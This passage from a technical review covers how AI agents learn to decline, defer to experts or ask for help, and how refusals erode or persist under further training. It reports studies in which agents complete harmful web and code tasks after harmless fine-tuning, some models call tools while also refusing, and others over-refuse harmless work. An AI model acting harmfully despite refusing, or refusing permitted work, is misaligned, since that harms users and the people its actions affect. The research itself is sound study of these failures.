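Takehi and colleagues suggest that the original request gets lost among the tool outputs, and that models focus too much on describing what the tools found. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this alone is weak evidence for the first idea, since a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures in every model tested, which is better evidence.

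These average changes are modest, but individual models can differ far more. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but that its behaviour with tools diverged from its refusal on 52% of those requests. Command-R-7B refused about as often in chat, but its divergence rate was only about a fifth as high. A model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour with tools.

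A model can refuse and act in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests and a tool for fetching web pages. When a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. Fetching a page does little harm, but the same pattern with a payment tool would be another form of post-hoc abstention. Mistral-7B seldom called the tool, but 64.5% of its responses without a call were harmful, so not calling the tool did not mean refusing the request.

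Imitation learning helps explain why a model that refuses in chat can still act when it has tools. Raising the probability of a refusal directly lowers the score of each alternative output in proportion to that output's current probability. Suppose a model gives a tool call a probability of 0.1% in an ordinary chat and 50% when it has tools. A refusal example from the chat then directly lowers the call's score only 1/500 as much as the same example with tools would. Any further effect on tool calls has to come through weights that the two situations share.

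Nawal and colleagues' training experiment suggests that this sharing exists but is unreliable. They fine-tuned each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these examples involved a tool. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. A fourth model also made fewer harmful calls, but it called the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Two others stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and the seventh produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

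Refusal learned as text can carry over to decisions about tools, but in four of the seven models the training also damaged ordinary tool use. Each result comes from a single training run, and every run used the same settings, so other settings might have worked better for those four. Nawal and colleagues did not train any model directly on when to withhold a call, as MOSAIC does with its refusal tool, so we don't know how much of the gap such training would close.

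## Deferring to someone else, and what is learned after declining

An agent that abstains collects a fixed reward, but the result of deferring depends on whoever takes over, so an agent that defers has to learn about someone else's ability as well as its own. It may also see what the other party decided, whereas an agent that refuses never finds out how the task would have gone.

### The loss of whoever decides

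*Learning to defer* means training a system to choose, case by case, between deciding and passing the decision to an expert. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the loss as

- ℓ(system's answer, truth) if the system answers
- ℓ(expert's answer, truth) if it defers.

If all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the system to be right about that case. This rule can disagree with Chow's fixed-threshold rule. With a threshold of 50%, Chow's rule would have an agent answer when it is 70% likely to be right, but the agent should defer if a booking clerk would be right 90% of the time. Chow's rule would also have the agent abstain when it is 40% likely to be right, but it should not defer to a clerk who would be right only 30% of the time.

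Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, write the loss for deferring as α · [expert is wrong] + δ, where the bracket is 1 or 0 and δ is the cost of consulting the expert. The system should then defer when

P(system wrong) > α · P(expert wrong) + δ.

Learning to defer is the case where α is 1. If α is 0, the penalty is fixed at δ whatever the expert does, which is abstention under Chow's rule.

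The expert's chance of being right is hard to estimate when the expert knows things the agent does not. Suppose the clerk is right 95% of the time about customers who phoned ahead and 40% of the time about the rest, the two groups are equally large, and the agent cannot tell them apart. To the agent, the clerk appears to be right 67.5% of the time. If the agent is right 70% of the time, it never defers, even though deferring only for the customers who phoned would raise accuracy to 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that an agent in this position will probably have some excess error that no amount of training can remove.

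Handing over the decision can also be worse than asking for information. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, the correct label depends on two yes-or-no facts. The system has one, the expert has the other, and each alone is right half of the time. No rule for choosing between them does better than 50%, but a system that asks the expert for the missing fact is always right. Similarly, the travel agent has the list of free seats, and the traveller knows whether an aisle seat will do. If the agent can ask in only a tenth of its cases, Pugnana and colleagues' optimal rule is to ask in those where the traveller's answer would reduce the expected loss most.

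### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question and 5 for making a mistake, and the answer always prevents the mistake. If the chance of a mistake without asking is e, the average penalty is 5e for acting and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask when e exceeds 0.2. If the person's answer would still leave a 10% chance of a mistake, the average penalty for asking is 1.5 and the threshold rises to 0.3.

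*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this trade-off to a simulated household robot. (This is a different group from the He and colleagues who studied confidence targets.) The robot works for a simulated person over several days, with one decision point per hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. It observes camera images, the time of day and a record of earlier interactions. From these it infers what the person intends, and then which task would help. At each stage it chooses between Ask and NoAsk, within a daily limit on questions.

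One version learns from the loss

c_err · e · P(NoAsk) + c_ask · P(Ask),

where e is 1 if acting without asking would have led to a mistake and 0 otherwise. Averaged over similar situations, this loss is lowest when the robot always asks if e is above c_ask/c_err and never asks if it is below. With costs of 1 and 5 that is the 0.2 rule. (He and colleagues apply this ratio as a cut-off on P(Ask), although the derivation puts the threshold on the chance of a mistake.)

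Their main version uses reinforcement learning, with updates at the end of each day. With c as the cost of a question, the rewards are:

| | A question was needed | No question was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − c | −c |
| NoAsk | −1 | 1 |

Asking earns e − c on average and not asking earns 1 − 2e, so asking is better when e exceeds (1 + c)/3. At c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. Even at c = 0, the robot should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above one third, because an unnecessary question forfeits the point for acting correctly. A designer who wanted the robot to ask when that chance is 20% could not get this by lowering c to zero.

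He and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding when to ask. Policies that asked questions generally identified the person's needs better than ones that never did. The two versions described above reached high task accuracy with relatively few questions. A prompted model that saw two worked examples was also accurate, but it asked the most questions. The two trained versions often asked many questions at first and fewer later, as expected if the robot was learning from the answers. But the simulated person always gave the true answer, and an automated judge checked the robot's choices after every step, so the robot got much more feedback than it would in a real household.

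### Decisions in sequence

In a longer task, the agent can also postpone the question. Suppose the travel agent thinks there is a 30% chance that no window seat is left, and, as before, the penalty is 1 for asking and 5 for cancelling wrongly. Cancelling the old flight straight away has an average penalty of 1.5, so under the rule for a single decision, the agent should ask. But if it first looks at the seat map, which carries no penalty, and asks only if the map is full, the average penalty falls to 0.3. It can postpone the question while it looks because looking changes nothing, but it must decide whether to ask before it cancels the flight.

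The value of asking in a sequence is

Q(s, ask) = −c + E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the situation after the reply, when the agent is back in control. If asking ended the episode, the agent would lose the second term.

The agent also needs to know how likely the whole run is to fail, which its confidence at each step does not determine. Suppose each of ten steps is 95% likely to be right. If errors are independent, about 40% of runs contain at least one error. If the errors all occur in the same runs, only 5% of runs contain any. An agent that should ask when the chance of failure exceeds 20% should therefore ask in the first case but not in the second. Lin and colleagues make this point formally. They also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

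### A robot that asks its supervisor

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy for a robot that explores tunnels and rough ground. The policy observes recent movement, the area explored, the time since the last alert and maps of nearby obstacles, then chooses whether to continue alone or request help. If it requests help, a supervisor can set a waypoint for the robot to drive to before it resumes exploring by itself.

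The policy learned *offline*, from recordings of 134 simulated episodes rather than by trying out actions of its own. Recordings provide little evidence about actions that rarely appear in them, so the method lowers its value estimates for those actions. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention, which are the two quantities compared in learning to defer.

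Each step earned +1 if the explored area grew and −1 if it did not. Requests had their own rewards:

- If help came and the area then grew, the reward was 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the growth in area.
- If help came and the area did not grow, the reward was −1.
- If no help came, the reward was +1 if the robot stayed stuck and −1 if it got going by itself.

Since Δ is positive in the first case, any successful intervention earns between 6 and 11 points, even if the robot would have freed itself. A step of progress alone earns 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed 40 simulated situations with and without the help to check whether it made a difference. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

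In simulation, the robot explored 232 square metres under the policy with expert-like supervisors and 217 with novice-like ones. Under a fixed rule that called for help when the robot stopped moving or finding new ground, it explored 199 and 190. Planning ahead does not fully explain the gain, because without the two extra predictions, the robot explored less under the reinforcement learning policy than under LinUCB, a simpler method that considers only the immediate reward (220 against 224 with experts, 199 against 206 with novices).

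Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors, in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking objects that the robot had detected.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

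The learned policy requested help less often, and each request helped more. It mostly requested help when it predicted little progress alone, and in those cases it did so more often when it predicted that help would work. A policy that had only changed how often it requested help overall would not show this pattern. The supervisors' ratings of trust and of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly between conditions, and most participants were novices.

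### When not acting hands over control

An agent can also choose at every step whether to defer to another program. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adds a "lazy" action to a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. When the agent chooses this action, a default policy makes the move for that step. Any other action reduces the agent's reward by η, so the agent is penalized for taking control but not for deferring.

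The best rule depends on what Jacq and colleagues call the lazy-gap,

G(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − Σ_a π̄(a | s) · Q(s, a),

where π̄ is the default policy and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. The agent should take control when G(s) exceeds η. If turning left is worth 0.9, turning right is worth 0.1 and the default policy picks at random, the gap is 0.4. The agent should steer if control costs 0.1 and leave it to chance if control costs 0.5.

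In one test, the agent had to cross three rivers by slippery bridges. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges, where a fall lost the agent 100 points. The optimal agent took control only on the bridges. In the Atari game Breakout, with a random default policy, a trained agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle. In Gravitar, agents that acted in fewer than 10% of steps scored almost as much as a standard agent that always acted.

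Jacq and colleagues also prove that deferring everywhere is right when η, the penalty for taking control, is at least as large as the biggest lazy-gap, calculated with the default policy's own values. Engineers can use this to tell whether an agent that always defers is behaving sensibly or has failed to train. In practice, the penalty needs careful tuning. In a maze with a small reward near the start and a treasure further on, agents with no penalty settled for the small reward. With a penalty of 0.03 they learned to reach the treasure, but with a penalty of 0.05 they never took control.

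The effect of the lazy action is whatever the default policy does next, so taking it is almost always fatal on the bridges but works perfectly on land. A null output is the special case in which the default is to do nothing.

### What a refusal leaves unknown

An agent that refuses a task outright cannot learn that it should have accepted, because, unlike an agent that picks the lazy action, it does not see what happens next.

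Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a success, loses 1 for a failure and gets 0 for declining, so the break-even success rate is 50%. The agent succeeds at one kind of booking 70% of the time, but only four of its first ten attempts succeeded. About one such agent in twenty would do this badly or worse. It now estimates its success rate at 40% and declines. Declining produces no new evidence, so the estimate stays at 40% and the agent keeps declining. It loses an average of 0.4 points each time, or 400 points over 1,000 bookings.

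The opposite error, overconfidence, corrects itself. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time but estimates 70% will keep trying, fail often and lower its estimate. An agent that learns only from its own attempts will therefore tend to correct its overconfidence but not its excessive caution.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced a model of this situation in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* and developed it further in *Apple tasting* (2000). A learner inspects a series of apples and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting*, by Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a spam filter, whose users seldom check the messages it removes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner records a star instead of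 a label for each discarded apple.

Helmbold and colleagues showed what the missing labels cost. Take a method that always sees the label and makes at most M₊ mistakes of tasting rotten apples and M₋ of discarding good ones. They converted any such method into one that sees labels only after tasting and makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

mistakes on average over T apples. With M₊ and M₋ both equal to 5, the bound rises from 10 mistakes to about 452 over 10,000 apples. Only the wrongly discarded apples are multiplied by T, since the learner discovers the other mistakes as it makes them.

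How much this matters depends on which tasks are feasible. Raman and colleagues compare a world in which every kind of apple but one is good with a world in which only one kind is good. A learner that sees every label needs to make at most one mistake in either world. Under apple tasting, the learner still needs only one mistake in the first world, because it can taste everything until it meets the bad kind. In the second, the number of mistakes grows with the square root of T. An agent that can do most of what people ask can therefore learn its limits by trying, with few failures. An agent that should decline nearly everything must either fail many times to find the few tasks it can do, or risk missing them.

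#### Trying some tasks anyway

The usual remedy is for an agent to attempt a few of the tasks it would decline based on its current estimate. If the booking agent attempts 5% of them, its estimate passes 50% after about six more attempts, on average. That takes about 120 bookings and forfeits roughly 46 points. If its true success rate had been 40% after all, the same policy would have lost about 10 points over 1,000 bookings.

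The attempts need not be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first widely applicable method that involves no chance. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* describes another approach, which uses the uncertainty of each prediction to decide what to explore. In a simple version, the agent would decline only if its estimated chance of success plus two standard errors is below 50%. After four successes in ten attempts, that total is about 71%, so the agent would keep trying, but after forty in a hundred it is 49.8%, so the agent would stop.

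Such experiments are reasonable for window seats but not for irreversible or harmful actions. They are also of little use for refusals in the strict sense, because an agent has no reason to find out whether it can do a task it should not do.

In GRPO training, other attempts at the same question can supply the missing evidence if the model answers in at least one of them. The problem is worse after deployment because each request usually gets only one response.

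### What deferring can teach

Suppose the booking agent passes each doubtful case to a clerk, but first records what it would have done. If the clerk is always right and each case has one correct answer, the agent's record matches the clerk's choice 70% of the time. After ten cases, the agent's estimate of its own success rate rises on average from 4 out of 10 to 11 out of 20, or 55%, and it starts handling the bookings itself. Learning this took ten questions to the clerk and risked no failures.

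This depends on the clerk. If the agent and the clerk are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated and almost never produce the same wrong answer, they agree in only about 49% of cases. The agent would then keep deferring even though it is as good as the clerk. Agreement can also understate ability when several answers are acceptable. In a longer task, the clerk's choice does not show where the agent's own choice would have led. Jiang and colleagues could find that out only by replaying the situation in a simulator.

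Not asking an expert can also leave a learner without feedback. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), a learner could label its training data with an easily computed heuristic or ask an expert. A classifier predicted when the two would disagree. Asking only in those cases left the learner unaware of disagreements the classifier had missed, so it also asked in some of the other cases, using one of Helmbold and colleagues' apple-tasting algorithms. Declining and acting can both create this blind spot when nobody checks the result.

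*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) built a theory of learning, called KWIK, around the informative kind of declining. The learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it observes the answer, and these examples make later declines unnecessary. A problem is KWIK-learnable if the learner can limit how many times it needs to decline.

A simple KWIK learner keeps a list of candidate rules. Suppose there are eight possible rules for which fares the airline will rebook, and one is correct. If all remaining rules agree about a request, the agent acts. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", the clerk answers, and at least one rule is eliminated. The agent therefore asks at most seven questions and never makes a mistake. If it followed the majority of the remaining rules instead, each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so it could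 make at most three. With a penalty of 1 per question and 5 per mistake, the worst-case total is 7 for asking and 15 for following the majority. With 1,000 candidate rules, the totals are 999 and 45, so avoiding every mistake can lead to a much larger total penalty.

A neural network doesn't keep such a list, so it cannot check whether every remaining rule agrees. It can use its confidence estimate instead, but that estimate can be wrong. The clerk's answers must also be added to the training data, either as examples to imitate or as evidence about whether the agent would have been right. Otherwise the agent learns no more from deferring to the clerk than from refusing.

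## How refusals are held in a network and whether they survive further training

Further learning, whether from a clerk's answers or from new tasks, also changes the weights that produce an agent's refusals. In some experiments, further training on tasks that never called for declining removed almost all of a model's abstentions, but in another it barely reduced the agent's ability to avoid harm. Knowing how a network produces a refusal helps explain the difference.

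### A default that recognition suppresses

Researchers at Anthropic traced the internal signals behind individual words in the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model produced an apology for being unable to find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" *features* (patterns of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept) promoted this reply. These features seem to be active by default, because they receive input from other features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model output "Basketball".

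The researchers also changed the features directly. Activating the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, and weakening them sometimes made it express uncertainty about Jordan. But activating the unknown-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and many changes had to be far stronger than the natural signals to have any effect, so the circuit is only part of the explanation. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already reported directions in a network's activity that mark known and unknown subjects. Changing these could make a model decline questions about a subject it knew or invent details about one it didn't.

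Abstaining of this kind involves activity in the network, because the "can't answer" features raise the probability of an apology. It resembles inaction because the model does it by default, unless recognition prevents it. The default also comes from training. When Claude completed a plain sentence about Batkin's sport, outside any conversation, it guessed pickleball instead of abstaining.

Refusing a harmful request seems to need a trigger. Researchers found that in Claude, features for particular dangers activated more general features for harmful requests, which then produced the refusal. They suggest that the network learns about many separate dangers while learning to predict text, and fine-tuning later connects them to refusing.

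Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of declining directly. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. One prompt asked about something that does not exist, one made a harmful or sensitive request, and the other two were acceptable versions of these. In six models, they measured how the network's internal state shifted between each prompt that it should decline and the acceptable version. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. (They also report that each shift has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction, but this follows from the cosine by geometry. Even two unrelated directions would score 0.71.)

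A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge-based abstentions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Signals specific to each kind appeared mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe a process in which the decision to decline comes first and the grounds for it are added later. Their evidence comes from clear cases, because they kept only the sets that all six models handled as intended.

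When a model writes out its reasoning, whether it refuses may be determined only during that reasoning. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain agreed much more than replies that shared only a prompt, so the reasoning affected the outcome. They then studied the 32 prompts per model where the reasoning mattered most. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model would refuse, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about written safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually. The comparison covers only one model of each type, so it cannot establish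 that the training caused the difference. It does show that a refusal can depend on a few early words, which later training might easily change.

### How a reward for answers removes abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On a test set of problems with essential information removed, the trained models abstained at most 2% of the time. On another set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

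The loss follows from the reward. Suppose the model abstains on a problem with probability u, and its answer would be right with probability q. The average reward is

(1 − u) · q,

which falls as u rises unless q is zero. This is the three-way reward with λ = 0.

The training problems all had answers, though, so the reward cannot explain by itself why the models also stopped abstaining on unanswerable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov give a formula for this kind of spillover. Treat declining as a yes-or-no choice, and let x_j be the log-odds of declining on a problem j that is not in the training batch. With n attempts per problem and advantages measured from the group's mean, one update changes x_j by about

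η · Σ_i P_i · ⟨∇x_i, ∇x_j⟩,

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training problems. The term in angle brackets measures how far the weights that control declining on problem i also control it on problem j. P_i is the push from problem i, which averages

(n − 1) · u_i · (1 − u_i) · (reward for declining − average reward for answering).

With Shi and colleagues' reward, the last factor is −q_i. Every problem that the model sometimes solves and sometimes declines therefore pushes against declining, and shared weights carry the push to problems without an answer. (They used PPO, an older method that estimates the average with a second network, so the factor n − 1 does not apply, but the sign is the same.)

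The KL penalty was far too weak to prevent this. Dropping from a 30% abstention rate to zero adds a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. Shi and colleagues set β at 0.001, so the penalty was less than 0.0004 points.

#### Mixing in problems without an answer

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned 1. This is a form of *rehearsal*, in which later training includes examples of an earlier skill so that the model does not lose it. The table gives percentages after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

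| Model | Abstains on unanswerable maths | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Correct on grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

A general readiness to abstain cannot explain the first three rows. Suppose a model answers 40% of the answerable problems correctly but cannot tell which problems are answerable. Each extra abstention then gains an average of 0.1 points from the unanswerable tenth of problems and loses 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 points from the rest, so training would push the model to answer everything. The models had to learn to distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones to abstain this often on the former and remain this accurate on the latter.

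The smallest model learned this only from a mixture with more unanswerable problems. With 30% unanswerable, it abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable test problems and largely kept its accuracy on answerable ones. In the same calculation, the gain from abstaining more is 0.3 for this mixture and the loss is 0.28, so the two almost cancel. One explanation is that, with the 10% mixture, the push towards answering removed the model's abstentions before it could learn when they were right. A 1% mixture had little effect on any of the models. At 50%, accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

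The models had trained only on mathematics, so their abstentions on factual questions are some evidence that abstention carried over to a new subject. That evidence is limited because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that abstained on every factual question would also have scored 100% on them. A test that paired unanswerable factual questions with answerable ones would have exposed such a model.

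Rehearsal does not always work this well. When Zhang and colleagues trained search agents with unanswerable questions, the agents refused either far too often or hardly ever, and supervised fine-tuning with added refusals left the refusal rate at only 10% to 13%.

### Abstention at each stage of training

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages, so a loss at one stage may undo a gain from another. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured this with Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises and answers that nobody knows. Starting from a Llama model that had only learned to predict text, they found that

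- supervised fine-tuning raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but sharply lowered it on questions that lacked necessary context
- training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses generally raised it further
- reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions that a program can check lowered it.

They suspect that the fine-tuning examples included few questions with missing context. If so, a model can lose one kind of abstention while gaining others, depending on what the demonstrations cover. The calculation for Shi and colleagues' reward would predict the drop in the last stage.

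A model can also become worse at abstaining without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the 24% average loss from reasoning training, mentioned earlier, by comparing two models with the chat models they were built from. One was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on its distilled models, so imitating the reasoning of a teacher trained to find answers was apparently enough to reduce abstention. Raising the other model's reasoning limit from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

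#### What remains after the abstentions have gone

The reasoning models often gave a definite answer after reasoning that included expressions of doubt. Some of these expressions may be stylistic, because counting them as abstention also produced more false alarms, especially for a model trained to interrupt itself with "Wait". But other evidence also suggests that models can detect a problem and still answer.

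*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models pointed out the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on and often answered. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, some models ended up claiming that every goal could be derived from the rules. A simple classifier fitted to the network's activity before training could still identify from these models' activity which goals were derivable. Similarly, the models that Che and colleagues trained into near-total refusal could still answer the easy questions when forced to.

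In these cases, training changed the response more than the information behind it. This fits the view that declining is a learned link between noticing a reason to stop and stopping. Such a link may be quicker to restore than the underlying knowledge, although none of these experiments compared how long each takes to restore.

#### Rewarding the model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to strengthen the link by discouraging reasoning after the model has found the gap. Their reward is

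r = 0.5 + 0.5 · a − 0.5 · (n − k)/n,

where a is 1 if the final response is right and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that identifies missing information. For an unanswerable question, the right response is to abstain. Suppose the model notices the gap in sentence 5. If it reasons for 20 sentences and then abstains, it earns about 0.63. If it stops after 8 sentences and abstains, it earns 0.81. (It could also raise its reward by noticing the gap later, but on average this did not happen.)

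Training four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters improved abstention by 14.7% on average, shortened their reasoning by 44%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 percentage points.

Only part of the improvement in abstention came from the efficiency term. Abstention also rose with a reward for correctness alone and with an ordinary length penalty. In all three cases, about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them was rewarded, which probably accounts for much of the gain. The efficiency term's clearer benefit was that it shortened the reasoning with less loss of accuracy, since the ordinary length penalty reduced accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of question.

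### Agents that learn only from harmless tasks

Fine-tuning an agent on demonstrations of harmless work can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used only harmless demonstrations to fine-tune three open models to navigate websites, and those three plus two commercial models to write and run code. The table shows how the agents handled harmful tasks before and after fine-tuning, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the other two, assuming that no run counted as both.

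| Task and model | Refuses | Completes the harmful task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 8 | 24 → 62 | 44 → 30 |
| Web, GLM-4-9B | 3 → 5 | 27 → 54 | 70 → 41 |
| Web, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 → 13 | 14 → 57 | 83 → 30 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 15 → 3 | 43 → 66 | 41 → 31 |
| Code, GLM-4-9B | 14 → 1 | 63 → 72 | 23 → 26 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 6 → 3 | 58 → 86 | 36 → 11 |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 40 → 37 | 30 → 42 | 30 → 21 |
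| Code, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 → 3 | 50 → 78 | 30 → 19 |

Refusals fell in six of the eight comparisons, while harmful completions rose in all of them. The last column helps explain the difference. Before fine-tuning, Qwen neither refused nor completed 83% of the harmful web tasks, presumably because it was not yet good enough to finish them. Fine-tuning raised its refusals by about 10 points and its harmful completions by 43. For Llama on the web tasks, harmful completions rose by 38 points, and lost refusals can account for at most 24 of those. The rest must come from tasks that the agent had previously failed without refusing.

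Where refusals disappeared, the first words of the reply seem to matter. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, its most probable opening words were ones that begin a task. All the demonstrations start by acting, so training on them makes such openings more likely, and this can spread to harmful requests.

Hahm and colleagues also searched automatically for a short passage to place at the start of the agent's replies, scoring candidates on both refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. Without changing the weights, the best passages raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in code. Success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8%. The fine-tuned networks could therefore still distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones, at least when their replies began with suitable words. Starting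 each reply with "I can't" instead made Llama refuse every harmful web task, but it also cut success on harmless ones by more than half.

### Eighty-one demonstrations of refusing

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, included refusals from the start when they trained SCOPE, an agent that controls a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 of finishing a task while avoiding a hazard (such as a fake login page), and 81 of refusing. The refusals, 3% of the total, covered harmful requests and tasks with no safe way to finish.

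They tested ability on ordinary tasks with OSWorld and safety with OS-BLIND, where harmless-sounding instructions can lead to harm. The table gives the share of OSWorld tasks the agent completed and the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which it avoided the harmful outcome.

| Training | Completes ordinary tasks | Avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2 | 13.0 |
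| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| All three | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 64.3 |

When Kang and colleagues left out the 81 refusals but kept the number of training steps the same, harm avoidance fell from 66.3% to 13.0%. In another version, they replaced the hazard demonstrations with more refusals. Harm avoidance was 66.7%, but the agent completed only 43.2% of ordinary tasks.

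The last row shows whether the effect of the training lasted. Harm avoidance fell by just 2 points, even though the reinforcement learning used only ordinary tasks and rewarded only completing them. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 tasks, on which 2 points would be about six tasks, so the drop may be due to chance.

"Avoids harm" is a broad measure, though. It counts refusing, finishing the task safely and failing by accident as the same result. Accidental failure probably explains little of the 66.3%. The untrained agent avoided harm only 5% of the time, including by accidental failure, and the trained agent was better at ordinary tasks, so it should not have failed by accident much more often. But the measure does not separate refusals from safe completions, so refusals could have fallen during reinforcement learning while safe completions rose to replace them.

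#### Why the refusals may have survived

One possible reason comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, in which the push against declining is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is how often the policy declines the training tasks. With groups of eight and a 50% chance of completing a task, the push is −0.32 when the policy declines 10% of the time, but only −0.0035 when it declines 0.1% of the time. An agent that refuses harmful requests and almost never refuses ordinary ones would rarely refuse during this training. Training would then have few refusals to penalize, so it would do little to weaken the refusals the agent had already learned. The same lack of exploration prevents a policy from learning to decline.

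By contrast, every prompt invited Shi and colleagues' models to say "I don't know", and the training problems looked much like the unanswerable ones. Whenever a model abstained on a problem it could sometimes solve, training could teach it not to abstain.

Confirming this explanation would require counting refusals during SCOPE's reinforcement learning. The explanation also does not apply to Hahm and colleagues' agents, which were trained by imitation, because imitation raises the probability of the demonstrated actions whether or not the policy ever samples a refusal.

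The amount of further training may also matter. Shi and colleagues trained on about 205,000 responses, in 200 updates of 1,024 each. One pass through SCOPE's 961 reinforcement learning tasks, with eight attempts at each, is about 7,700 runs, though each run has many steps. SCOPE's learning rate was also five times lower. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to the length of training they used.

### Comparing the cases

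The table sets the main results side by side. "Later training" means the stage whose effect on declining the researchers measured.

| Study | Form of declining | What later training favoured | Declining in later training | Effect on declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
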